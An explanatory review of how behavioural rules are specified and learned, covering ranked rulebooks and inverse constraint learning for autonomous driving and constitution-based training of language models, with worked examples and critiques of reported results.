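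Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, tackles the problem of prediction. Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebooks, gives each rule $r$ a risk measure $\rho$, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold $\gamma$ for acceptable risk. A planned path $\tau$ then scores

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\ 0\},$$

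where $r_\tau$ is the uncertain violation that the path will cause. In the worked example, a car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Some may step out by accident, and others may step out because they think a slowing car is giving way.

| What the car does | Chance that someone steps out | Squared speed at impact | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
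| Keep its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep its speed, one metre further over | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding pedestrians is the top rule, followed by lane keeping, with traffic flow and comfort at the bottom. If the designer accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone, the car keeps its speed and position, because that breaks no other rule. If the designer accepts only a lower risk, the car moves over if the lane rule allows a one-metre shift, and brakes if it doesn't. An algorithm that learned the acceptable risk from impatient passengers could leave the safety rule on top and still make the car hit more people. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding the best policy under such a rulebook when the designer can calculate each risk but has no formula for it. The results still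 depend on how accurately the designer can estimate pedestrians' behaviour.

How the top rules are written also affects what the car does. In one simulation by Censi and colleagues, the car can't stop in time and must hit one of two vehicles. With a single collision rule, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down. The researchers then split the rule in two, ranking the avoidance of collisions that are the car's own fault above the avoidance of those that are someone else's. With this change, the car stays in its lane and crashes at a higher speed into the vehicle coming the wrong way. Both rulebooks put collisions first, but the second avoids blame by allowing a harder crash. A manufacturer has an obvious interest in that choice. Censi and colleagues say engineers should not make it, and that national and global regulation should set the rules on safety and liability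 after public debate.

The planning software must also respect the order of the rules, which can require a lot of computation. According to *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a planner may in the worst case have to solve $2^N$ optimisation problems for $N$ levels of priority. The paper's method combines the rules into one reward that preserves their ranking and solves only two problems, so it can replan about seven to ten times a second. An ordinary weighted sum is simpler, but with fixed weights, a large enough gain on minor rules can outweigh a loss on a major one, as Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues note in *Lexicographic Descent* (2024). Their algorithm shrinks the lower rules' weights as it searches. It provably approaches solutions that no small change could improve on the top rule, though a quite different path might still be safer.

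### Asking a crowd of drivers

Regulators who wanted to set the order after public debate would need to know what people consider reasonable driving. Helou, Dusi and colleagues studied this in *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021) at Motional, a self-driving company that grew out of nuTonomy. They simulated 92 traffic scenarios with several ways of driving through each, and showed pairs of videos to 65 people who had each driven at least 20,000 miles in North America. The annotators made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, each time choosing the more reasonable drive. Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. Helou and colleagues compared it with models that took the rules' violation scores as input and learned from the judgements.

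| Method | Agreement with the crowd's overall preference |
|---|---|
| Experts' rulebook, with a small decision tree for pairs it left open | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression, a weighted sum of violations | 79.1% |
| Random forest, a vote among many decision trees | 82.3% |
| Median annotator | 84.1% |

The differences between the methods are only slightly larger than the variation in their results from one split of the data to another. Much of the disagreement comes from pairs that divided the annotators almost evenly. The rulebook with its decision tree matched the majority on 57% of these pairs, compared with 87% of the pairs with the most agreement. A good model could score above the annotators' 84.1%, which reflects how often a typical person matches the majority.

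These averages don't show how serious the mistakes are. In one pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred hitting the vehicle, and the rulebook ranked the pair the same way, but logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. The models had plenty of collision examples, since about 14% of the pairs involved one, but they were trained to match the annotators as often as possible, so a terrible mistake counted no more than a trivial one. Setting the safety rules by hand prevents this mistake but lowers agreement with the annotators by a few points.

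The crowd also exposed faults in the experts' rules. In one pair, the car changed lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians on the pavement, and none of the 14 annotators preferred this, which suggests that the required distance was too large. Other pairs showed that the rulebook lacked a rule about yielding at crossings. Strict priority also caused problems. All 14 annotators preferred a drive that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, although the experts had ranked staying on the correct side higher. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

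The evidence covers only sunny weather on two simple maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. Other road users never reacted to the car, and the videos did not always make clear whether it had hit something. Annotators watching a video also can't feel a sudden stop, so their judgements are weak evidence about comfort.

### ScenicRules and its error score

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger rulebook as part of a benchmark for driving software. The rulebook formalises 19 objectives, most of them as temporal-logic formulas, and gives each a violation score. The researchers sometimes had to go beyond the standard robustness value. For example, when a car leaves the road, they measure how much of it is outside. That number stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so they add the squared distance from the road.

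Nineteen rules allow more than $10^{35}$ partial orders, so Chang and colleagues sort the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and rank the groups. They tested five of the groups on the 92 Reasonable Crowd scenarios, because the data were not sufficient to test progress and comfort. One fixed order, with the safety-critical group first, matched the crowd's judgement on 80.9% of pairs. Tuning the rules' thresholds on part of the data raised agreement on the rest to 81.8%, close to the random forest's result.

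The wording of a rule can matter even when accuracy hardly changes. The researchers first classified vehicles as ahead, left or right using the path the car was going to take, then tried using the direction it was facing. Agreement rose by less than a point, but a different rule decided the comparison in 251 pairs. Two rulebooks can therefore match people's judgements about equally well but reach the same choice through different rules, which matters to anyone who has to explain a crash.

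To grade a whole drive with one number, the benchmark gives each objective a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of objectives ranked below it, and adds up the weights of those the car violated. In the researchers' example, "no collision" has three objectives below it and weighs $2^3 = 8$. The next objective has two below it and weighs 4. The last two, one of which is clearance on the right, have none below them and weigh 1 each. A car that collides and also passes too close on the right scores 8 + 1 = 9. With these weights, violating one objective always adds more to the score than violating every objective below it. In this example, a collision adds 8, while violating the other three objectives adds 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

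The score does not reflect severity, so a scrape and a fatal crash both add 8. It also compares objectives that the rulebook leaves unranked, giving more weight to whichever has more objectives below it. It is still useful for finding bad failures. Chang and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 and used it in simulations based partly on real collision reports from California. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, a simple program that follows a set path averaged 0.47, and one trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0.25. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians, the two were almost equal.

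### One order, or one for every scene

Chang and colleagues also used an algorithm to choose a separate order for each of the 92 crowd-judged scenarios. It starts from the default order, tries swapping each pair of groups, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with the crowd, and repeats until no swap helps. The safety-critical group always stays on top. Agreement rose to 86%, or to 85% when the algorithm could swap only neighbouring groups. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context.

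Context probably matters, but these figures are weak evidence of how much. The 86% equals the best result any choice of orders could achieve on these judgements, so the algorithm was evidently tested on the same judgements it had learned from. Scenarios average about 18 pairs, so a gain of five points means agreeing with people on less than one extra pair per scenario. The algorithm could also choose among 24 orders of the four movable groups each time, so some of the improvement would appear even if the crowd had a single order in mind and sometimes judged carelessly. A fairer test would learn the order from some scenarios and predict people's judgements in other, similar ones.

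One case suggests that some of the effect is real. Several pedestrians walk up close to the car, and the default rule order makes it swerve to keep its distance. Most annotators preferred it to hold its course, since the pedestrians were the ones who had come close. The algorithm then ranked predictable driving above clearance in that scenario.

Giving each scenario its own ranking has drawbacks that an accuracy figure doesn't measure. A regulator can read one ranking of five groups in a minute, and a pedestrian can roughly learn what to expect from it, but 92 rankings would be hard to review and harder to remember. They also wouldn't help on a street that resembles none of the 92 scenarios, unless something else picked the ranking. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses a model that processes images and text to interpret each scene and select which rule-based scores apply. Its preference test has 862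 pairs, with preferences supplied by GPT-4 and checked by people. Its developers removed ambiguous pairs, so a good result would be weak evidence of how well it handles close calls, where the choice of rule matters most.

A manufacturer could instead publish a few rankings of the rules, along with the conditions that trigger each one. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above keeping to the correct side of the road, and that a car with weak brakes might give more priority to keeping its distance. For the approaching pedestrians, they suggest scoring a gap differently when the car closes it than when someone else does. The rule would then include the crowd's reason, so the same published ranking could cover both situations.

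## Inferring rules from how people actually drive

Helou and colleagues' annotators judged videos of simulated drives, so they could not feel a sudden stop as people in a real car can. Researchers can instead record people driving and infer the rules they seem to follow. They have plenty of data to work with, since four datasets listed in *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), all recorded from vehicles, total nearly 3,000 hours of traffic.

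Inverse constraint learning assumes that drivers pursue a known goal, such as arriving quickly. If they repeatedly avoid an action that would help them achieve that goal, the algorithm looks for a rule that would explain why.

### Turning restraint into a rule

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the better a course of action serves the goal, the likelier people are to choose it. Let $R(\xi)$ measure how well a drive $\xi$ serves the goal. The probability of $N$ recorded drives under a set of rules $C$ is then

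$$P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi_i)}{Z(C)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 1 if the drive obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over the drives that the rules permit. Forbidding a drive shrinks $Z(C)$, which makes every remaining drive more likely. The best rules therefore permit every drive that people actually took and exclude as much as possible of what they would have done without the rules.

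Suppose drivers are stuck behind a tractor on a road with a solid centre line. Without a rule against crossing the line, the model assigns a probability of one half to a driver crossing it to overtake, but all 20 recorded drivers stay behind. Adding the rule "do not cross" halves $Z(C)$, which doubles the probability of each recorded drive and makes the 20 recordings together $2^{20}$ (about a million) times more likely.

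That number depends heavily on the assumed goal. If drivers were in less of a hurry and only 10% would have crossed without the rule, the rule would make the recordings about eight times likelier. For an action that 1% would have taken, the factor is about 1.2, so the algorithm can barely detect rules against things few people want to do. In a simulated grid world, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and left, because paths to the bottom-right corner would rarely include that move. A ban on driving the wrong way down a motorway would be hard to learn for the same reason.

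Taken literally, the formula favours banning everything that nobody did. To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add one ban at a time, starting with the one that explains most, and stop when the next would explain too little. They tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, after learning the volunteers' goal from earlier walks without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the floor but also banned three squares that were free.

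### Allowing for the occasional offender

If one of the 20 drivers crosses the line, the strict rule has a likelihood of zero, however many others stay behind the tractor. Real traffic always contains such drivers, so researchers often use soft constraints. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines these as limits on the average violation across drives, so some drives may exceed the limit if others stay below it.

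In the tractor example, a soft rule could subtract a penalty from the value of any drive that crosses the line. A penalty of about 2.9 lowers the predicted chance of crossing from 50% to 5%, which matches the one driver in 20 who crossed. The recordings are then about 20,000 times more likely than with no rule, so they still support a rule, though less strongly than if no one had crossed.

Real driving also involves too many situations to list. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from Scobee and Sastry's formula, and later methods of this kind train a neural network to estimate how permissible each action is in each situation. The network can handle continuous speeds and distances, but nobody can read the rule it has learned.

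### ILCL: a game between a rule miner and a learner

Some rules concern order and timing, such as waiting until a light turns green. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) searches for such rules as temporal logic formulas, which people can read. It alternates between two programs. A learner uses reinforcement learning to find the most rewarding behaviour that the current formula permits. A rule miner then looks for a formula that this behaviour breaks but every demonstration satisfies. If the learner takes a shortcut that the demonstrators avoided, the miner tries to find a rule against it.

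The miner keeps a population of formulas and scores each by the share of the learner's attempts it excludes. A formula that excludes even one demonstration scores zero, and long formulas lose points. The miner combines parts of the best formulas, changes them at random and tunes their numerical thresholds. After several rounds, the system keeps the formula whose policy's behavior is closest to the demonstrators'.

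Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on robot tasks with rules they had written themselves, so they could count violations of the true rules. They compared it with three methods that learn constraints that don't involve timing and two that learn rewards for behaviour with several stages. ILCL broke the true rules least often. In new environments, the other methods broke them in more than 85% of attempts, except that one did better at wiping a surface, though it often got stuck at the start. ILCL still broke the rule in 63.3% of attempts at fitting a peg into a shallow hole, partly because its learner allows some violations in exchange for reward.

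To separate bad formulas from bad obedience, the researchers also took one learned formula per task and counted only attempts that obeyed it:

| True rule | Attempts that obeyed the learned formula but broke the true rule |
|---|---|
| Always avoid red areas, and avoid blue ones until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue areas in that order | 18.5% |
| Press firmly while wiping between two points, and not before | 0% |
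| Keep the peg in contact with the hole and gripper while inserting it | 11.2% |

A robot that starts at a red area immediately satisfies the learned formula for visiting areas in order, so it never has to visit green or blue. Demonstrations that start elsewhere can't reveal this gap, just as GenEth's six cases couldn't reveal how its principle would apply to a swerve to spare a pedestrian.

None of these tasks involves traffic, and ILCL would need changes before it could learn from real driving. Because one violation reduces a formula's score to zero, the system would reject "stop at red" if a single recorded driver ran a red light.

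### What DRIVE's 0.0% measures

*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns soft rules from drone recordings of German traffic in three datasets: inD for intersections, highD for motorways and rounD for roundabouts. The system learns a cost, $\phi$, for each movement of a car from one moment to the next. The model makes a movement's probability proportional to $e^{-\phi}$, so movements typical of the recorded drivers should have a low cost. A movement breaks the learned soft rule if its cost exceeds 0.05.

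A planner then searches for a fast route that obeys the soft rule and several limits the researchers set by hand, including a top speed of 50 km/h and a gap of ten metres to the car in front. They trained the system on 80% of the 384 trajectories in one inD recording and also tested it on a second inD recording and the other two datasets.

The paper's main result is a soft-constraint violation rate of 0.0%, which is the share of moments at which a planned drive breaks the rule that DRIVE itself learned. The rate doesn't measure compliance with traffic law, and no person judged whether the drives were acceptable. The other methods also did well by this measure. They were beam search, which tries many sequences of actions and keeps the most promising, and two reinforcement learning methods, CPO and MDP-ICL.

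| Violations | DRIVE | CPO | MDP-ICL | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned soft rule, first inD recording | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Learned soft rule, second recording | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Gap to the car in front, first recording | 1.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 1.37% |
| Gap to the car in front, second recording | 3.31% | 3.45% | 3.28% | 3.83% |
| Average over the rules, first recording | 1.81% | 1.64% | 1.77% | 2.56% |
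| Average over the rules, second recording | 3.08% | 3.05% | 2.86% | 6.68% |

In the paper's table, CPO and MDP-ICL have slightly lower average violation rates than DRIVE on both recordings, although the text describes DRIVE's rate as the lowest. On the roundabouts and motorways, DRIVE again broke its soft rule 0.00% of the time, but it broke the rule on gaps, labelled "collision" in the results, 4.70% and 4.58% of the time.

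If no planned drive on a motorway breaks a soft rule learned at intersections, the rule may have generalised well, or it may be too loose to forbid much. The second explanation is plausible because the training formula, as printed, treats the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1 as a constant. The best fit is then a cost of zero for every movement, which no drive could violate. The software may handle this differently, and the paper's pictures show the forbidden areas coming to match real obstacles. A stronger test would apply the learned rule to clearly bad drives, such as cutting across a pavement, and count how many break it.

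### When most drivers speed

Even a flawless algorithm would learn only what drivers commonly do, which may be illegal. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) compared driving with traffic rules in the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which covers six American cities. Just over half of drivers always stayed at least three seconds behind the car in front. That gap is recommended practice in the United States, so keeping a shorter one is not necessarily an offence. Drivers kept strictly to the speed limit a little over 60% of the time, and very few went more than a third over it. The 60% figure excludes cars travelling below 80% of the limit, so overall compliance was higher.

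Suppose 14 of 20 recorded drivers exceed a 50 km/h limit, and the fastest reaches 61 km/h. A strict rule must permit everything in the recordings, so the lowest speed cap the algorithm can learn is 61 km/h. More data would not lower the cap, because each new recording can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

A soft rule handles the fastest driver better but still fails to recover the speed limit. If 90% of drivers would speed without any rule, a penalty of about 1.35 brings this down to the observed 70%. The algorithm has learned that something discourages speeding, but speeding still scores higher than not speeding, so a car designed to pick the higher-scoring option would speed every time. Such a car would always do what most of the recorded drivers did. If only 30% of them had sped, the penalty would be about 3.0 and the car would never speed.

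*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar problem in a test for these algorithms. The test uses a simulated car that starts at a speed taken from the highD recordings. The researchers tried limits of 108 and 126 km/h, which are closer to those of most countries, but many recorded cars were already going faster, so the simulated car often broke the limit from the start, whatever it did next. The benchmark's final limit is 144 km/h. Driving at that speed may have been legal for the recorded drivers, since the paper describes German motorways as having no speed limit, but it would be illegal in most other countries.

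Drivers' habits also depend on enforcement. Bogdoll and colleagues suggest that people may obey speed limits more closely than rules on following distance because the penalties for speeding are much higher. An algorithm would then learn a weaker rule about following distance, even if tailgating were just as dangerous.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents a method that groups drivers by style, from cautious to aggressive, and infers the constraints that all the groups share. This should stop the method from mistaking one group's caution for a general rule. But if the aggressive group speeds, the method would miss the official speed limit, because not every group obeys it.

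### Several rules that fit the same recordings

Drivers who stay behind a tractor may do so because of a solid line, or because a bend ahead hides oncoming traffic. If every recording comes from a bend with a solid line, "do not cross a solid line" and "do not overtake near a bend" fit the data equally well. But a car following only the rule about bends would cross a solid line on a straight road, and one following only the rule about lines would overtake near an unmarked bend. Recordings of a straight road with a solid line could show which rule is right, but more recordings of the same bend can't.

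Liu and colleagues explain that it is generally impossible to identify the true constraints from demonstrations alone. Researchers usually prefer the smallest set of rules that explains the behaviour, but the simplicity of those rules is weak evidence that they match the law, which contains many exceptions.

Whether a car learns a ban or a penalty can also matter. In an example adapted from the survey, a shortcut past a school is worth 10 to a driver and a detour is worth 9, yet everyone takes the detour. Recordings of these drivers fit both a ban on the shortcut and a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the shortcut's value to 8.5. If roadworks then reduce the detour's value to 8, a car that learned the penalty drives past the school, while a car that learned the ban still takes the detour.

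A designer must also decide how to treat behaviour that never appears in the recordings. One method in the survey treats all such behaviour as unsafe, which avoids having to know the drivers' goal but can leave a car unable to cope with a new task. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) look for a compromise between excessive caution and rewarding actions that may be unsafe. Another method in the survey lets the designer set a confidence level and learns a rule that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. It also indicates when enough demonstrations have been collected. This seems the more useful approach for driving because the designer can see when the evidence is too thin, though it still assumes that the demonstrators were obeying the rule.

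### What local custom adds to the written code

Defenders of learning from behaviour can reply that the written code is incomplete. German law, for example, requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly, but Bogdoll and colleagues had to borrow the American three-second rule to turn this into a number. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports similar gaps in the definitions behind German rules for dual carriageways. Its researchers used real traffic data to make the terms more precise and found that people broke the resulting rules to varying degrees.

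Driving customs can also vary locally in ways that a national code doesn't capture. Li and colleagues measured the gaps in oncoming traffic that turning drivers accepted at six Chinese intersections. The median ranged from 3.6 seconds in Changchun to 7.55 seconds at one intersection in Chongqing, although the Chongqing sample was small. A car that waited for a 7.55-second gap in Changchun might hold up the traffic behind it. But the medians also varied from 5 to 7.55 seconds across Chongqing's three intersections, and Li and colleagues think that layout, visibility and room to manoeuvre all affect the gaps drivers accept. A gap learned at one intersection may therefore be wrong for another in the same city.

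The case for inferring rules from driving behaviour is strongest when the law leaves a quantity open and the inferred value can be checked against something besides custom. For instance, braking distances can show whether the gap most drivers keep is long enough to stop in. The case is much weaker when the law already gives a number. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that small deviations keep traffic flowing and are socially accepted, but they measured how often drivers deviate, not whether pedestrians or cyclists accept it. DRIVE avoids part of this problem by setting its speed cap by hand. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) goes further and derives driving requirements from traffic law, so common offences don't weaken them.

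How people usually behave on the road is a more reliable basis for predicting their movements than for deciding how close to them a car may drive. At the Xi'an intersection in Li and colleagues' data, pedestrians and riders of two-wheelers cross up to 35 metres of road with no island to wait on. Of the 1,447 whose paths the researchers analysed, 266 spent at least three seconds moving slowly or standing in the middle of the road. An autonomous car needs to predict this behaviour. But these people may be waiting in traffic only because they have nowhere else to stand, so their behaviour doesn't show that they accept cars passing close by.

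## Constitutions for language models, learned from public input and preference data

Companies that build language models often set out their governance rules as a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". They do so because people can put their reasons into words and a language model can follow written rules. A recording of behavior, such as drivers waiting behind a tractor, doesn't include those reasons.

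The simplest way to use a constitution is to put it in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. A developer can also train the model on it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced a method for this in 2022 called Constitutional AI. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) describes a version with two stages. In the first stage, a model answers a question, criticises its answer against one randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train a model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the trained model writes two answers to each of several thousand further questions, and another language model decides which answer better fits a randomly chosen principle. These decisions replace the human comparisons used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

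Because principles are chosen at random, an idea that appears in three principles has about three times the influence of an idea that appears in one. A constitution can therefore give some ideas more weight than others even if nobody intended it.

A company's staff can write the principles, and some researchers have found constitutions by searching in simulation. Three other methods start from what people say or choose.

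### A constitution chosen by vote

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the American public in 2023 to help write rules for a chatbot. The organizers recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population on age, gender, income and region. All of them had read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements.

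Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, which left 275 statements. For example, they rejected a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. That reason is weaker now that language models can send messages and use other software, and a public vote could address whether they should report crimes.

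Polis sorted the voters into two groups according to how they voted. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

They call this group-aware consensus. The larger group had about 65% of the voters, so two imaginary statements might score as follows:

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone agrees | Consensus score |
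|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 65% | 87% | 0.64 |
| B | 82% | 90% | 85% | 0.74 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so B would enter the constitution and A would not, even though A has more supporters. The researchers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length because they did not know whether training would work otherwise.

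Chance probably decided some of the close cases. If the votes were spread evenly, each of the 275 statements received at most about 140 votes, with around 50 from the smaller group. A score near the cut-off would then have a margin of error of about 0.1. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were within that margin of the cut-off.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper that relates AI alignment to legal theory, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The consensus score limits the majority's power, because either group can block a statement that the other supports. But the score protects only groups that Polis detects, so a minority whose members are spread across both groups, as wheelchair users might be, gets no veto.

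The score also filters out the issues that divide people most. The rejected statements include one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The finished constitution leaves that conflict for the trained model to settle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, and think that people need to choose these trade-offs much more carefully.

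### What changed when the public wrote the rules

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same.

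| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

On the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings, a 22-point lead means that raters would prefer one model's answers about 53% of the time, so the difference in harmlessness is small and only just statistically significant. The clearest benefit of the public constitution was in a test of social stereotypes, where its model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including disability. The emphasis on accessibility may explain part of that. The study had only one model per constitution, so it can't show how much such scores vary between training runs.

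The models also handled controversy differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. On political survey questions, the public's model declined more often, which made its answers slightly less like those of Americans of every political leaning. It may still have followed the Americans' principles it was trained on, since people who want an impartial chatbot may not want it to share their opinions.

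None of these tests measured whether a model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows any particular principle. Models may not follow some principles well because of how they were trained. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 post about the project, Anthropic's team says it probably made a mistake by training both models on the same questions. A principle about disability has little effect if few questions involve disability. Early versions of both models were also trained on too much data about avoiding harm, and they could respond to "hey" by apologising for their harmful behaviour. The team fixed this by giving that data less weight, without changing either constitution.

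### Working backwards from preferences

Voting on principles requires people to think in general terms. Developers already have large collections of judgements about particular answers, and Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to recover principles from them. They look for a constitution $c$ of at most $n$ principles that best enables a language model $M$ to reproduce people's choices:

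$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n.$$

Here $p_o$ is the set of original choices and $p_M(c)$ is the set the model makes when it follows $c$.

A language model examines each comparison between two answers and suggests principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The system groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every comparison, either choosing an answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The system discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons or that don't help predict which answer was preferred, and ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones. A principle that is right 60 times and wrong 40 times scores 20, so it outranks one that is right 15 times and never wrong. This favours broad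 principles over reliable ones that seldom apply, which is a drawback if the rare cases are dangerous.

It is hard to tell how well this works on ordinary preferences, because language models already predict them well without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed the human choices in one dataset, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the better one. From 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o produced a constitution that raised its agreement with new reversed choices from 27% to 66%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitution, an early sign that results depend on which model applies the principles.

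The method can also reveal biases. In two large collections of human choices, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the principle of picking the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to about 97% of comparisons and predicted the human choice in about 57% of those, only slightly better than a coin toss. Few people would vote for such a principle, and a developer who found it in a learned constitution could delete it. The same bias would be harder to find and remove if it were hidden in the weights of a neural network.

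Findeis and colleagues also produced constitutions for two individual users, one from 9 choices and the other from 12. Each constitution improved predictions of its own user's choices but did not transfer well to the other user's. There was too little data to set any aside for testing, so the experiment shows that three principles can describe about ten choices, but not that they would predict new ones.

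### Why a choice doesn't reveal its reason

Bell and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people explain their choices. A user types that they have "a flurk in my glooben". One response says it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer response says it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. The annotators preferred the longer one.

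The annotators wrote that the first response seemed a little snarky and that asking for English was dismissive. A language model given only their choice might infer instead that people like detail. The principles "give more detail" and "don't be dismissive" both predict this choice, so it can't show which one the annotators were using. The principles would predict different choices between a short, kind response and a long, condescending one. But if kind responses in the dataset also tend to be longer, even thousands of comparisons may do little to separate the two principles.

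The drivers behind the tractor posed the same problem, since either a solid line or a blind bend could explain why they waited. Here, researchers can ask people to explain their choices. The explanations may be incomplete, because people sometimes justify a choice after making it, but the explanations rule out many of the guesses a language model might make.

### Adding reasons and values

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, draws on the reasons that HelpSteer2 annotators gave for their choices and on statements in the PRISM survey about how AI should behave in general. The PRISM statements cover concerns that seldom arise when people compare ordinary answers. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM statements but only 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons, and words related to safety appeared in 10.7% and 2.5%, respectively.

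The method has four steps:

1. Generation. A language model turns each reason into a general principle and splits each statement of values into separate principles.
2. Clustering. The system represents each principle as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups similar ones. For the survey statements, it uses a method meant to keep groups of people with different values represented.
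3. Summary. A language model writes one principle that captures the five most central members of each cluster.
4. Selection. The system scores the summaries and takes half of the final list from each source.

Principles drawn from reasons are scored by how well they predict people's choices:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant comparisons} + 9}.$$

The 9 added to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in 9 of 10 relevant comparisons scores 9/19, or 0.47, while one that is right in 70 of 100 scores 70/109, or 0.64. Survey statements don't come with choices to predict, so the system prefers clusters of statements with similar meanings, as a rough sign of consensus. This measures how similar the statements in a cluster are, not how many people would support the summary. Bell and colleagues warn that the scores are not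 expressions of support and that stakeholders should discuss and ratify any constitution before a developer uses it.

They compared a ten-principle constitution made this way with one made by the inverse method, which used only the HelpSteer2 choices. Fifty-one people saw both lists:

| Question | Grounded ahead | Inverse ahead | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
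| Which should govern AI for the US population? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has the better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Which could a diverse community better accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Which is more coherent? | 25 | 9 | 16 |

For the last two rows, Bell and colleagues report that the grounded constitution won 71% and 74% of the time, excluding ties. With ties included, only about half of the participants rated it higher on either row.

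Participants clearly preferred the grounded constitution overall, but the comparison doesn't show that people's reasons were the cause, because the grounded method also used the survey of values and the inverse method did not. All ten inverse principles concern things like detail, structure and relevance, while the grounded list includes avoiding harmful information and acting without bias. In all 70 written explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness, the participant preferred the grounded list. The researchers could test the value of reasons by comparing principles learned from the same choices with and without the reasons.

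When fifty other people rated principles from both lists one at a time, the advantage disappeared. The inverse principles had slightly higher averages on every measure, though most of the gaps were within the margin of error. A principle such as "Directly answers the user's specific request" is hard to object to by itself, but a list of only such principles leaves out safety, which a reader can notice only by seeing the whole list.

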